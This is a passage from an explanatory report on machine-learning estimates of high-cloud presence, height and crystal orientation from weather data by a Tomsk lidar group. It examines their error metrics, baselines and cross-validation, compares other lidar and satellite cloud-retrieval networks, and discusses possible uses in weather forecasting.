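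Penzin and colleagues measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC AUC. The curve plots the share of cloudy cases that the model detects against the share of clear cases that it wrongly labels cloudy, at every score threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen cloudy case scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. If three cloudy cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two clear cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the cloudy case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

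The model's AUC was 0.87–0.88 for the presence of clouds and 0.77–0.78 for their absence. A single yes-or-no model would have the same AUC for both on the same test cases, because its score for "no cloud" is 1 minus its score for "cloud". Switching from one to the other reverses both the ranking of the cases and the order that counts as correct, so the AUC stays the same. Penzin and colleagues must therefore have used two models, two sets of test cases or more than two categories.

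The most likely explanation is that they defined presence and absence by different thresholds of total cloud cover and treated the cases in between separately. If so, the lower value would mean the model is worse at recognising a sky without high clouds. That would be unsurprising, because an observer who overlooks thin cirrus records a clear sky in the weather that produces cirrus.

Error rates can be estimated from an AUC by assuming that the scores of cloudy and clear cases follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.88 can be set to detect 80% of cloudy cases with false alarms in 20% of clear ones. For an AUC of 0.78, the figures are about 71% and 29%. Precision, the share of positive answers that are right, also depends on how common the clouds are. With 80% detection and 20% false alarms, it would be about 74% if high clouds were present 42% of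 the time, as in the lidar archive, but only 31% if they were present 10% of the time. Penzin and colleagues describe precision, recall (the share of clouds detected) and F1 (which combines the two) as balanced, but their summary has no numbers for them.

ERA5 already calculates how much of the sky high clouds cover, so it is the natural benchmark for such a model. A study of low clouds, described by the US government's atmospheric measurement programme ARM, made this kind of comparison. Its researchers trained XGBoost models on large-scale weather data and used satellite measurements to evaluate the cloud cover in ERA5 and in two versions of a climate model. The Tomsk group has not yet done the same for high clouds. Its AUC of 0.88 shows that the weather data contain useful information about cirrus, but not that the new model extracts more of it than ECMWF's own cloud scheme.

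### Estimating a cloud's height

To predict the height of a cloud's centre, Kuchinskaia and colleagues had 779 observations, which they divided at random into four equal parts, or folds. They trained a model on three folds, measured its error on the fourth, and repeated this until each fold had served once as the test. This method, called cross-validation, uses every observation for testing but never to test a model trained on it, which is useful when there are too few observations to set some aside permanently. For the matrix elements, they had 312 observations and used two folds.

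The table gives the lowest and highest errors among the folds. "Forest" is a random forest of 100 trees, and "network" is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The inputs to both were weather profiles compressed with either principal component analysis (PCA) or an autoencoder.

| Predicted quantity | Forest, PCA | Network, PCA | Forest, autoencoder | Network, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
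| Height of cloud centre | 1.05–1.18 km | 1.22–1.43 km | 1.07–1.18 km | 1.32–1.39 km |
| Distance from centre to boundary | 0.42–0.49 km | 0.49–0.60 km | 0.45–0.50 km | 0.51–0.58 km |
| m22 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17–0.19 |
| m33 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.18–0.22 | 0.21–0.22 |
| m44 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.18–0.21 | 0.20–0.22 |

The group calls these values standard deviations, the same label it gave to the squared errors in its compression results. Here the label is close to correct, because the height values are root-mean-square errors and the matrix values probably are too. If the height values were squared errors, the true error would be about 33 metres, which is less than the lidar's finest height step and far below the error of about 1 km that the group describes.

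The errors vary little between folds, which the group takes as a sign that the data are homogeneous. The size of the variation supports this. With about 195 test cases per fold, chance alone should make a root-mean-square error vary by about 5%, or 55 metres here, and the forest's four PCA results vary by 54 metres.

An error of 1.1 km matters when estimating the cloud's effect on climate. Air in the troposphere cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre, so the cloud's temperature would be wrong by about 7 °C. For an ice cloud at −50 °C that absorbs all the heat from below, this would change the calculated emission to space by about 18 W/m². The effect would be smaller for thin cirrus.

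Kuchinskaia and colleagues considered the height error too large for practical use. In their 2024 survey of the lidar data, Bryukhanov and colleagues report the same four forest results, rounded to the metre, and call the accuracy good. The two papers share many authors, and the group submitted the survey in July 2023 and the more sceptical paper in January 2024. Neither verdict can be assessed without knowing the intended use. An error of 1.1 km is small enough for distinguishing cirrus from low cloud, but far too large for advising an aircraft which flight level to avoid.

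### What a simple guess would achieve

A model shows skill only if it beats a guess that uses no weather data. If cloud centres are spread evenly between heights a and b, always guessing the middle gives a root-mean-square error of

(b − a) / √12

Kuchinskaia and colleagues give 6–10 km as the usual height of high-level clouds. If heights were spread evenly over that range, always guessing 8 km would give an error of 4 / √12, or 1.15 km, barely worse than the forest's 1.10 km. This comparison depends strongly on the assumed range, as the next table shows. The last column gives the share of the variance in height that a model with an error of 1.10 km would explain, calculated as 1 − (1.10 / error of the constant guess)².

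| Assumed range of cloud centres | Error of always guessing the middle | Variance explained by the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 km | 1.15 km | 9% |
| 6–11 km | 1.44 km | 42% |
| 5–12 km | 2.02 km | 70% |

The true spread of the clouds' centre heights is unclear. The survey by Bryukhanov and colleagues shows high-level clouds throughout the range from 5 to 12 km, but that range includes the clouds' bases and tops, so their centres must lie closer together. Pustovalov's slides list typical figures for each type of high cloud, with bases between 6 and 10 km and thicknesses from 0.2 to 5 km. Adding half the thickness to the base puts the centres between about 6 and 11.5 km. The middle row of the table is therefore the most plausible, although real clouds aren't spread evenly. If they cluster near the two heights where the group most often found flat-lying crystals, the spread is wider and the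 forest's skill is greater.

The group's graphs also show that the model has some skill. When Kuchinskaia and colleagues plotted the estimated heights against the measured ones, the points roughly followed a rising straight line, whereas a model that always guessed the average would produce a flat one. A few points lay very far from the line, which the group suspects was due to errors in the measured heights or unusual conditions when those clouds formed. Such points strongly affect a root-mean-square error, so a median error would better describe the model's usual performance. If, for illustration, 5% of the estimates were wrong by 3 km, the root-mean-square error for the other 95% would be only about 0.9 km.

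A stricter baseline would use the season or the height of the tropopause, the upper boundary of the troposphere, which rises and falls with the weather. If a simple rule such as "one kilometre below the tropopause" came within 1.1 km of the measured heights, the forest would have learned little beyond that rule.

A baseline is even more necessary for judging the estimates of cloud boundaries. The group predicted the distance from the cloud's centre to its boundary, which is half its thickness, with an average error of 0.46 km for the forest with PCA. The error in the full thickness is then about 0.93 km, while many of the clouds in Pustovalov's slides are less than 1 km thick. If thicknesses were spread evenly from 0.2 to 3 km, the range he gives for ordinary cirrus, guessing the middle would give an error of 0.40 km in the half-thickness, which is smaller than the forest's. With a range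 of 0.2 to 5 km, which includes the thickest veils of cirrostratus, the guess would have a larger error than the forest, at 0.69 km. Locating a cloud's top requires both the centre and the half-thickness, and if their errors are independent, the combined error is √(1.10² + 0.46²), or about 1.2 km.

Both 2024 papers describe checking the height predictions against the 172 series with faint clouds, but neither gives a separate error for those series. A separate error would be useful because faint clouds are probably thinner than the rest and may form in different weather.

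### Why the forests beat the networks

In the table of 2024 results, the forest had a lower error than the network in 27 of the 28 fold-by-fold comparisons and tied in the other. For cloud height, the network's error was about a fifth larger.

Small samples favour forests because of the averaging. A single deep decision tree fits its training data closely, noise included, and would look quite different if a few observations changed. If each tree's prediction has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two trees have a correlation of ρ, the average of B trees has a variance of

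ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.3 between them (an illustrative figure), the variance falls to 0.31σ², which almost halves the random part of the error. Forests keep the correlation low by training each tree on a different random sample of the observations, and often by choosing each split from only some of the inputs.

A forest also can't predict a cloud height outside the range of its training data, such as 20 km, because each prediction is an average of heights from that data. A network fits a smooth formula and can give strange values for weather unlike any in its training data. Trees work equally well whether humidity runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, because each split only compares an input with a threshold.

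Kuchinskaia and colleagues attribute the networks' larger errors to the small dataset and the way they prepared the inputs. They had only standardized the inputs, and they suggest also transforming them to make their distributions more symmetrical. This might help a network but would make little difference to a forest. They also used the forest to check the networks' design, reasoning that a network with a larger error than the forest must have the wrong architecture. All the networks in the paper had larger errors than the forest and so failed this check.

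The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because it was between the average of 100 trees and a single network. Averaging several networks trained from different random starting weights would reduce their random error in the same way. The results are therefore poor evidence against neural networks in general, and provide little information about the deeper network that won the 2026 competition.

### Predicting the crystals' matrix

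Before training any models on the matrix, Kuchinskaia and colleagues looked at how its elements vary. Within a cloud, the elements fluctuated randomly around a constant value and showed no trend with height, so the group used the median to represent each measurement. From one cloud to another, only the diagonal elements m22, m33 and m44 varied substantially, while the others stayed near zero, as theory predicts. The group therefore predicted only those three.

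The group found a weak relationship between m22 and the weather, which the network with PCA could hardly detect, and a small dependence for m44. It describes m33 as independent of the weather in the results section, but in the conclusion it only calls for further study. Tomsk State University's report on the 2023–24 grant year lists all three as dependent on the weather, though it describes the dependence of some cloud properties as weak. The best method for m33 in that report was support vector regression, which predicts a value from the training cases most similar to the new one and ignores errors below a set tolerance.

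In theory, predicting m22, m33 and m44 is a single task if the crystals tumble or lie flat without a preferred compass direction, because the depolarization d then determines all three elements. Since m44 changes twice as much with d as the other two, a model's error should be the same for m22 and m33 and twice as large for m44. The forest with PCA came very close to this ratio for m22 and m44, with average errors of 0.13 and 0.245, but its error for m33 was 0.19 rather than the expected 0.13.

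Extra noise in the measurement of m33 could explain the difference. So could crystals aligned by the wind, because m22 and m33 then depend on the cloud's orientation relative to the lidar, whereas m44 doesn't. With so few observations, the three separate models the university proposes may not be the best approach. The group could instead combine the three measured elements into one estimate of d, which would average out some of the noise, and train a single model to predict it.

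The university's report also describes how the regression models failed, with their predictions drifting towards a constant. This normally happens when a model is trained to minimise squared error and its inputs are uninformative, because predicting the average then gives the smallest error. For illustration, suppose 30% of clouds are mirror-like with an m44 of −0.6 and the rest have an m44 of 0.1. If the weather data don't help distinguish the two kinds, the model will predict −0.11 every time. That value fits neither kind of cloud and never meets the group's limit of −0.4 for a specular area.

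Classification models, which choose between categories, did better, although the university gives no figures for them. It suggests that a cloud's matrix is mostly uniform except in specular (mirror-like) areas, and that the weather affects only how often these areas occur. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain why regression failed. If favourable weather raised the share of mirror-like clouds from 20% to 45%, the average m44 would change from −0.04 to about −0.22, and a regression model could in principle learn that. But the change is small compared with the variation between individual clouds, so a model may need many more than 156 training cases to find it.

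A classifier's accuracy would also need to be compared with a baseline of about 70%. About 30% of the high-level clouds the lidar recorded were specular, so a program that labeled every cloud "not specular" would be right about 70% of the time without using any weather data.

### Testing the Sun's position

The November 2024 preprint by Samokhvalov and colleagues reports the group's only published test on a separate block of time. The group wanted to know whether scattered sunlight affects the matrix. During the day the telescope collects sunlight as well as laser light, and the amount of sunlight that a cloud of aligned crystals scatters into it depends on the Sun's position. The group subtracts this background before calculating the matrix, so the Sun's position should make no difference. If adding the Sun's position to the inputs improved the predictions, the subtraction might not be removing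 all the sunlight.

The researchers described the Sun's position by its zenith angle (its angle from the point overhead) and its azimuth (its compass direction). They replaced each angle with its sine and cosine to avoid the jump from 360° to 0° at north. Wind direction, one of the five weather inputs, has the same jump, but in the preprint they mention the conversion only for the Sun.

They then trained random forests with and without the four solar numbers and tested them on the 65 observations set aside from 2020–2023. One version used all 65 weather values, and two others first compressed them to 15 or 9 numbers by principal component analysis. The preprint gives mean squared errors, and the table shows their square roots, which are in the same units as the matrix elements. Each pair lists the error without the Sun's position first, then the error with it.

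| Element | Uncompressed | PCA, 15 numbers | PCA, 9 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| m22 | 0.190 / 0.191 | 0.171 / 0.169 | 0.171 / 0.170 |
| m33 | 0.236 / 0.236 | 0.237 / 0.244 | 0.253 / 0.252 |
| m44 | 0.341 / 0.344 | 0.309 / 0.309 | 0.309 / 0.316 |

Adding the Sun's position slightly reduced the error in five of the nine cases and slightly increased it in the other four. The changes in squared error ranged from a 2.36% decrease to a 6.17% increase. The preprint's conclusion gives these figures as 1.5% and 6.47%, which don't match its own results. Samokhvalov and colleagues tentatively concluded that the Sun's position has no significant effect on the predictions.

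The result is only weak evidence that sunlight does not affect the measurements, because an effect of, say, 0.03 in m44 would be hard to detect with a model whose error is 0.3. A more direct test would be to measure one long-lasting cloud before and after sunset, or to compare day and night measurements of clouds in similar weather. The result also suggests that the season and time of day, which the Sun's position encodes, add little to what the weather profile already contains.

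The same table gives errors for both raw and compressed weather data, a comparison missing from the 2024 paper on neural networks. Compression reduced the forest's error by about 10% for m22 and m44 but did not help with m33. This fits the announcement's claim that training on raw data is ineffective, but the gain is modest and may be partly due to chance. With 65 test cases, chance alone makes a root-mean-square error uncertain by about 9%. The researchers also tried every number of components from 1 to 65 and kept the two numbers that gave the best results, apparently on the same 65 observations. Results selected this way usually look better than they would on new data.

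### When the same cloud is in both sets

A model's error on test data predicts its error on new clouds only if the test clouds are absent from the training data. Kuchinskaia and colleagues divided their observations at random and don't mention keeping measurements of the same cloud together. A large cirrus field can take hours to pass, so one cloud may appear in several consecutive lidar series. Three or four series fit into each hour of ERA5 data, so series from the same hour can have identical weather inputs and nearly the same cloud height.

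If one of these series is in the test fold, the others are probably in the training data. When a test series has two such neighbours, at least one of them is in the training data about 94% of the time with four folds and about 75% with two. The model can then score well just by matching the weather profile to one in the training data and repeating the height paired with it.

This could make a large difference. For illustration, if the typical error were 1.4 km for a new cloud but 0.3 km when the training data contain a neighbour, and half the test series had neighbours, the overall error would be about 1.0 km. The group's low variation between folds doesn't rule this out, since random division would lower the error in every fold about equally.

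The problem may also have exaggerated the forest's lead over the network. A deep tree can place a test series in the same small leaf as its neighbours and return their height almost exactly, whereas a network with 15 hidden neurons is too small to store many individual cases. Some of the forest's advantage could therefore come from memorising cases rather than from better modelling of how clouds depend on weather.

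The Sun-angle test largely avoids this problem because its test data came from a separate period. Its errors were larger than those in the 2024 cross-validation. For forests with PCA and no solar data, the average error rose from 0.13 to 0.17 for m22, from 0.19 to about 0.24 or 0.25 for m33, and from 0.245 to 0.31 for m44. These increases of roughly a quarter to a third are larger than chance would normally produce with samples of this size.

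Still, random division can't be assumed to explain the whole increase, because the two tests differ in other ways. The preprint used a different training set and 13 heights per profile instead of 31, and the clouds of 2020–2023 may have been harder to predict. The comparison is also weaker evidence than three separate results would be, because the three elements are theoretically related. But if the researchers chose the number of components using the test data, the preprint's errors are too low and the real gap is wider.

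The preprint gives no baseline either. If m44 had a standard deviation of 0.33 in the 65 test observations (an illustrative figure), an error of 0.31 would mean the weather explained only about 12% of the variance in m44. The group could calculate the real figure from its existing data.

It could also rerun the 2024 experiments, without new measurements, with each day or each year assigned whole to a single fold. Grouping by day would keep nearly all series from the same cloud together. Grouping by year would be stricter, because it would also test whether a relationship learned in some winters holds in others.

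In their survey, Bryukhanov and colleagues suggest that the matrix predictions are poor either because there are too few observations or because the matrices depend only weakly on the weather. To find out which, the group could train the same model on a quarter, a half and all of the training data and test each version on the same separate clouds. If the error is still falling with all the data, more lidar measurements should reduce it further. If it has levelled off, the model needs other information, such as how the air is moving. The database of 2,698 series that Tomsk State University described in its progress report to June 2025 would suit this test better than the 312 observations of 2024, provided the group calculates matrices for the older series.

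## How do other machine-learning methods recover cloud properties?

Most machine-learning methods infer a cloud's properties from light or radar waves that the cloud has scattered, absorbed or emitted. The published Tomsk models instead use the temperature, humidity and wind around the cloud.

This limits how accurate the Tomsk models can become. If a model predicts a property y from inputs x, its mean squared error can't fall below

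E[Var(y | x)]

which is the average variance of y among cases with the same inputs. Suppose clouds at 7 km and at 10 km are equally common in the same weather. The best guess is then 8.5 km, which is wrong by 1.5 km every time, however many examples the model has seen. A lidar tells the two clouds apart at once because their echoes arrive 20 microseconds apart.

A model that needs only weather data can estimate clouds where no instrument is measuring them. It could estimate clouds above Tomsk on rainy days or in years before the lidar existed. With a forecast as input, it could also predict clouds that haven't formed yet, which a lidar or satellite can't observe.

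Two of the methods below combine the two approaches by adding temperatures from a weather model to their lidar or satellite data. The method announced in September, which draws on both kinds of data, may do something similar.

### A lidar network in Cyprus

Peleg, Zeida-Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud fields and aerosol classification with lidar using advanced AI approach*, trained a network to classify everything above a lidar, including the parts of thick clouds that the laser can't reach. Their data came from an automated lidar in Limassol, Cyprus, between November 2016 and April 2018. They turned each day's data into an image covering heights up to 22.5 km, with each pixel spanning 90 seconds and 37 metres of height. They used 284 of these images for training, 40 for tuning and 80 for testing.

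The network is a U-Net, a design first used on medical images. It shrinks the image in steps to capture the overall pattern, then enlarges it again, restoring fine detail from the earlier steps. It assigns each pixel to one of 12 classes, including water droplets, ice crystals and several kinds of aerosol. Its inputs are seven lidar quantities, such as backscatter and depolarization at 532 nanometres, plus temperature and pressure from a weather model.

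Peleg and colleagues took their training labels from two existing classification schemes. They started with one that uses only lidar data. Wherever a cloud radar at the site detected cloud or precipitation, they replaced its labels with ones from Cloudnet, which combines radar, lidar, microwave radiometer and model data. Radar can penetrate clouds that block a laser, so the labels include clouds that the lidar couldn't detect.

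In a dense water cloud, the lidar signal usually disappears within a few hundred metres of the base. Peleg and colleagues filled the missing values with each quantity's overall average and added a second set of inputs marking which values were missing. The network could then learn what usually lies above a given pattern of cloud base, falling precipitation and temperature. The researchers acknowledge that its output above the point of signal loss is therefore an inference from similar days.

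### What the scores mean

Peleg and colleagues measured success mainly by the F1 score. For each class it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it and FN the number missed. A perfect result is 1.

The average score, weighted by the number of pixels in each class, was 0.96. However, 72% of the test pixels belonged to "no class", which is mostly empty sky at great heights, and the network scored 0.99 on those. Without them, the weighted average falls to 0.87. For the five cloud classes alone, which make up 4% of the pixels, it is 0.78.

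The network scored 0.81 on ice crystals. It found 79% of the ice pixels, and 83% of the pixels it labelled as ice were correct. It scored only 0.52 on water droplets, partly because it often confused them with "likely water droplets". The aerosol classes scored 0.92 to 0.96, but their labels came from rules applied to the same lidar data that the network received, so it mostly had to learn those rules. The cloud classes were a harder test because their labels drew partly on radar data that the network didn't have.

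Accuracy also fell with height. Above about 11 km, the average overlap between predicted and true areas was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a concern for using the method on cirrus. Peleg and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker signal and fewer training examples at those heights.

On 15 January 2017, a test day when the signal faded, the network found 94% of the ice pixels in a deep, layered cloud, but 31% of the pixels it labelled as ice were not ice. Many of the errors lay along the top and bottom of the ice cloud, so the network probably made the cloud too thick. These figures cover the whole day's image. The paper has no separate score for the pixels above the point of signal loss, although inferring those is its main innovation.

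### The referees' objections

The journal published referees' comments with *Cloud Fields and Aerosol Classification with Lidar using Advanced AI Approach* (2026), a preprint by Peleg, Zeida-Cohen and colleagues. One referee noted that Fuller and colleagues had done a very similar study in 2025 with a space-based lidar. Peleg and colleagues pointed out in reply that the studies differ, because Fuller's labels came only from lidar data and so that network couldn't learn what lies beyond the laser's reach.

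Another referee asked how the network could classify the air between 5 and 22.5 km if the signal disappeared at 5 km. Peleg and colleagues agreed that these results aren't observations and revised the paper to state this. The referee also found it paradoxical to depend on Cloudnet for training while suggesting that lidar might replace it. The team answered that they want to extend Cloudnet-style classification to sites that have only a lidar.

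The same referee asked how the network would perform without each input, particularly the model temperature and pressure. Peleg and colleagues hadn't tested this because of the computation required, but expected cloud classification to become moderately worse. This is a serious gap because any cloud below about −38 °C must be ice, so temperature alone could account for some of the network's success with ice. A simple rule based on temperature and the height at which the signal is lost would have been a useful baseline.

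The referee also questioned a logarithmic transformation of the inputs. Peleg and colleagues defended it as strictly necessary because backscatter values span several orders of magnitude. But in the final paper, the transformation left the skewness of the backscatter data almost unchanged (14.33 for one input both before and after), because the values are so small that log(1 + x) is practically equal to x. The network still worked, so this step probably mattered less than they thought.

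### Three-dimensional clouds from satellite images

Satellites that carry a radar or lidar can measure a cloud's vertical structure, but only along a narrow track. According to ESA's *AI creates near real time 3D cloud maps*, the American CloudSat satellite returned to the same place about every 16 days, and the newer European-Japanese EarthCARE takes more than 20 days. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, send images every 10 to 15 minutes, but these mostly show cloud tops. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks to predict the vertical profile from the image, using observations of the same cloud by both kinds of satellite.

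*C3DIR* (White, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses six geostationary imagers and EarthCARE data from August 2024 to March 2026. Its network estimates the amounts of ice, liquid cloud water and rain at 80 heights, 250 metres apart. It also receives temperature and humidity from a six-hour forecast, to help it separate the cloud's radiation from that of the air and ground.

A geostationary satellite views most places at a slant, which makes it hard to match the two kinds of data. Meteosat-9, one of the six, views Tomsk at about 73° from vertical, so a cloud 10 km up appears about 33 km from its true position. To account for this, White and colleagues traced each pixel's slanted line of sight and matched each height along it with the EarthCARE profile at that point. Even so, fewer than 2.2% of the points in a typical training volume had a label.

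When tested on dates kept out of its training, the network estimated the total thickness of ice cloud with an average absolute error of 0.84 km and a correlation of 0.91. Its daytime estimates of the total water in a cloudy column were typically off by a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.6 for an algorithm used for the US weather agency's current products.

As a more independent test, White and colleagues also compared the network's estimates with measurements from ground instruments in the southern United States for January to June 2024, before their EarthCARE data begin. Its cloud tops and bases were closer to the ground measurements than those in the US agency's products, but it underestimated the amount of liquid water.

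The network tends to overestimate small amounts of water and underestimate large ones, much as the predictions of the Tomsk regression models drifted toward a constant. It also merges thin layers. White and colleagues suspect that it may perform differently over land, because most of the matched data are from the open ocean.

In *Global 3D Reconstruction of Clouds & Tropical Cyclones*, Ermis, Freischem and colleagues (2025) combined images from three geostationary satellites with CloudSat profiles from 2006 to 2020. They first trained a network to fill in hidden parts of images, using 50,000 unlabelled images from each satellite, and then trained it to predict radar reflectivity, ice content and effective radius. Its root-mean-square error was lower than that of an earlier U-Net for all three properties. But these errors were measured against CloudSat data, and Ermis and colleagues want the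 model tested against data from aircraft, ground stations and EarthCARE before anyone uses it in practice.

*IceCloudNet* (Jeggle, Czerkawski and colleagues, 2024) used 89,229 image patches from 2007 to 2012 to recover ice content and the number of crystals in each volume of air. The number of crystals can help distinguish clouds that formed from freezing droplets from those that formed on solid particles. The model covers only latitudes between 30° north and 30° south. Ermis and colleagues cut off their images at 45° from the centre, so neither model covers Tomsk, at about 56° north.

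### How the Tomsk work compares

The table sets two of the Tomsk group's 2024 experiments beside the three methods with the most recent results.

| Work | Main inputs | Training data | Area | Properties recovered | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsk, cloud height | ERA5 weather | 779 observations, three quarters at a time | One site | Height of centre, half-thickness | Random quarters of the data |
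| Tomsk, crystals | ERA5 weather | 312 observations, half at a time | One site | m22, m33, m44 | Random halves of the data |
| Peleg and colleagues | Lidar, model temperature and pressure | 284 day-long images | One site | Type of cloud or aerosol at each height | 80 other days at the same site |
| White and colleagues | Satellite images, forecast temperature and humidity | About 19 months of matched EarthCARE data | Most of the globe outside the polar regions | Ice, liquid water and rain at each height | Separate dates, plus a ground site |
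| Ermis and colleagues | Satellite images | CloudSat profiles from 2006–2020, plus 150,000 unlabelled images | Within 45° of each image's centre | Radar reflectivity, ice content, effective radius | CloudSat profiles |

The number of examples in a dataset is a poor measure of how much information it contains. The Limassol training images have about 164 million pixels, but neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and all of them come from 284 days. The Limassol set still covers about 6,800 hours of observation, roughly 30 times the 216 hours in the Tomsk height set. However, the Tomsk observations span 14 years, compared with 18 months for Limassol, so they may include a wider range of weather than their small number suggests.

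White and colleagues ran the strongest tests. The Limassol test is stronger than randomly dividing the Tomsk measurements, because all the data from each day went into a single set. But the researchers balanced the sets by the mix of classes, apparently not by date, so a weather system that lasted two days could appear in both training and test data. Like the Tomsk models, theirs may not work at another site without retraining.

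The error figures are harder to compare. An F1 score of 0.81 for ice can't be converted into an error in kilometres, so it can't be compared with the Tomsk group's error of 1.1 km in cloud height. The thickness errors are both in kilometres, but the satellite network's 0.84 km is an average absolute error, while the Tomsk forest's figure of about 0.93 km is a root-mean-square error, which is usually larger for the same predictions. The satellite network's error is also more impressive because it covers everything from thin cirrus to deep storm clouds, while the Tomsk models were used only on high-level clouds.

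The Tomsk group could still compare the two methods directly by running White and colleagues' network on satellite images taken while its own lidar was measuring, then checking the cloud heights from both methods against the lidar's. The steep viewing angle would put the satellite method at a disadvantage, but the comparison would show whether weather data add anything over Siberia that a satellite image doesn't already provide.

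### Where the Tomsk data are unusual

None of these satellite or lidar networks recovers crystal orientation. More EarthCARE data wouldn't easily change this, because the satellite's lidar points about 3° away from vertical, partly to avoid the strong reflections from flat-lying crystals that the Tomsk lidar is used to detect. Few lidars measure the full backscattering phase matrix, and fewer still have an archive of these measurements going back to 2009. The Tomsk group's measurements could therefore be valuable training labels for other methods, as Cloudnet and EarthCARE data already are.

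The Tomsk group could also borrow a technique from satellite research. Ermis and colleagues found that training first on unlabelled images reduced the error for all three properties in general cloud scenes. The Tomsk group has far more satellite images than usable matrices, so it could train a network on the images alone, then use its few hundred matrices to train it to predict crystal orientation. The network would then have information about the cloud itself as well as the weather around it. It is uncertain whether an ordinary satellite image contains enough information to reveal flat-lying crystals, but the lidar archive would be a good way to test this.

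## Could the method improve weather forecasts and cyclone warnings?

The Tomsk group has not published a test of whether its method improves forecasts. Better knowledge of high-level clouds could help scientists refine the cloud formulas in a physical forecast model, correct a forecast's starting conditions, or give a machine-learning forecast model better inputs. The group's measurements are best suited to refining cloud formulas, though the gain would probably be small. Earlier cyclone warnings are the least likely benefit, because weather services usually detect a cyclone well before its cirrus reaches Tomsk.

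### Better cloud formulas

A physical model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations for motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. Most cloud processes are smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate them with formulas. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physical model with new formulas for convection and for the formation and growth of droplets and crystals. ECMWF (2026) expects them to make the model less likely to leave heavy rain in one place. It also reports better temperature and humidity forecasts near the tropopause, where cirrus is common.

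Even if the Tomsk group supplied a rule for when flat-lying crystals are likely, modellers would still need to know what share of the crystals lie flat, which the lidar doesn't measure. They would also need a radiation scheme that can use that share.

By a rough calculation, accounting for flat-lying crystals in cirrus would correct a temperature forecast by a few tenths of a degree at most, on some days. If a layer of cirrus reflects 50 W/m² of sunlight around midday and flat-lying crystals raise this by 40%, the highest figure that Wu and colleagues give, the ground receives 20 W/m² less. Over six hours, this would cool the lowest kilometre of air by about 0.4 °C if all of the loss came from the air. In practice, the ground and evaporation would absorb part of the loss, and most clouds have a weaker effect.

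Forecasts of wind and pressure can also improve a lot without better cloud forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's November 2024 model upgrade improved ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011. (An ensemble is a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states.) Scores for total cloud cover hardly changed. Better cirrus forecasts may likewise do little for the rest of the forecast, so the group would have to test separately whether they help.

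### Correcting the starting state

Data assimilation is the kind of correction that produces ERA5. ECMWF also uses it to produce the starting state of each forecast, called an analysis, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). The formula given earlier for a single temperature applies when an instrument measures the quantity directly. More generally, the program looks for the value of x that minimises

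J(x) = (x − x_f)² / σ_f² + Σ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where x_f and σ_f are again the forecast and its expected error, and yᵢ and σᵢ are each observation and its expected error. Hᵢ(x) is what the instrument would have recorded if x were true. For an observation made later in the time window, calculating Hᵢ(x) includes running the forecast model forward from x.

ECMWF's model does not represent crystal orientation, so it has no observation operator (H) to calculate the matrix element m44. The Tomsk group's random forest could serve as one, since it predicts m44 from the weather, but its error on separate test data was about 0.31. Suppose, for illustration, that changing the humidity by 20 percentage points changes the predicted m44 by 0.1. A measured m44 would then indicate the humidity only to within about 62 points. If the forecast humidity had an expected error of 20 points, the assimilation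 program would move it only 9% of the way toward the humidity inferred from m44. A cloud's presence and height would be more useful, because ice crystals can grow only where relative humidity over ice exceeds 100%. However, crystals also fall into drier air, so a cloud is imperfect evidence of high humidity.

A correction at Tomsk would mostly benefit places downwind. In a wind of 25 metres per second, air crosses a 31 km grid cell in about 20 minutes. If the wind is from the west, that air reaches the Krasnoyarsk area, about 500 km away, in less than six hours. The lidar's roughly 800 hours of data cover less than 1% of the time since 2009. According to *Behind every forecast* (Snell, 2026), ECMWF's forecasts use millions of observations, so the average effect of one lidar would be very hard to detect.

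A better analysis can make some forecasts worse at first. ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the same analysis as the physical model. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when the 2026 upgrade changed that analysis, the first version's errors in temperature 2 metres above the ground grew by up to 20%. Training the second version partly on the new analyses removed most of the problem. A forecasting centre that adds lidar data might have to retrain its learned models too.

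### Embeddings as input to a learned model

A learned forecast model uses relationships found in past weather instead of solving physical equations. Most such models depend on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses for both training and forecasting, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The Tomsk embeddings are a compressed form of ERA5, so they can't give these models new information, which would have to come from the lidar or satellites. The embeddings might reduce the computation needed to train a small model.

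An embedding of the air above Tomsk also covers too small an area for forecasting. In a wind of 25 metres per second, the air that will be over the city in 24 hours is now more than 2,000 km away. The embeddings from the student competition may cover a larger area, but the press accounts don't specify one.

ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP has the missing forecasting step, which it learns from observations alone, without ERA5 or an analysis. One part of the network converts observations into embeddings, a second moves them forward in time, and a third converts the result into predicted observations. Before each forecast, the network processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks. ECMWF lists satellite soundings, radiosondes, aircraft and surface stations among AI-DOP's current inputs, but no lidars. Adding the Tomsk lidar would be difficult because the network would have to learn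 how lidar signals relate to future weather from only about 2,700 measurement series, all from one place.

The group will also have to deal with ECMWF replacing ERA5 with ERA6. ECMWF expects to publish the first part of ERA6, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027, according to its *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). That part covers the whole lidar record, so the group could repeat its experiments with the new data. It would probably need to retrain its compression network, for the same reason that ECMWF had to retrain AIFS.

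### What cirrus reveals about a cyclone

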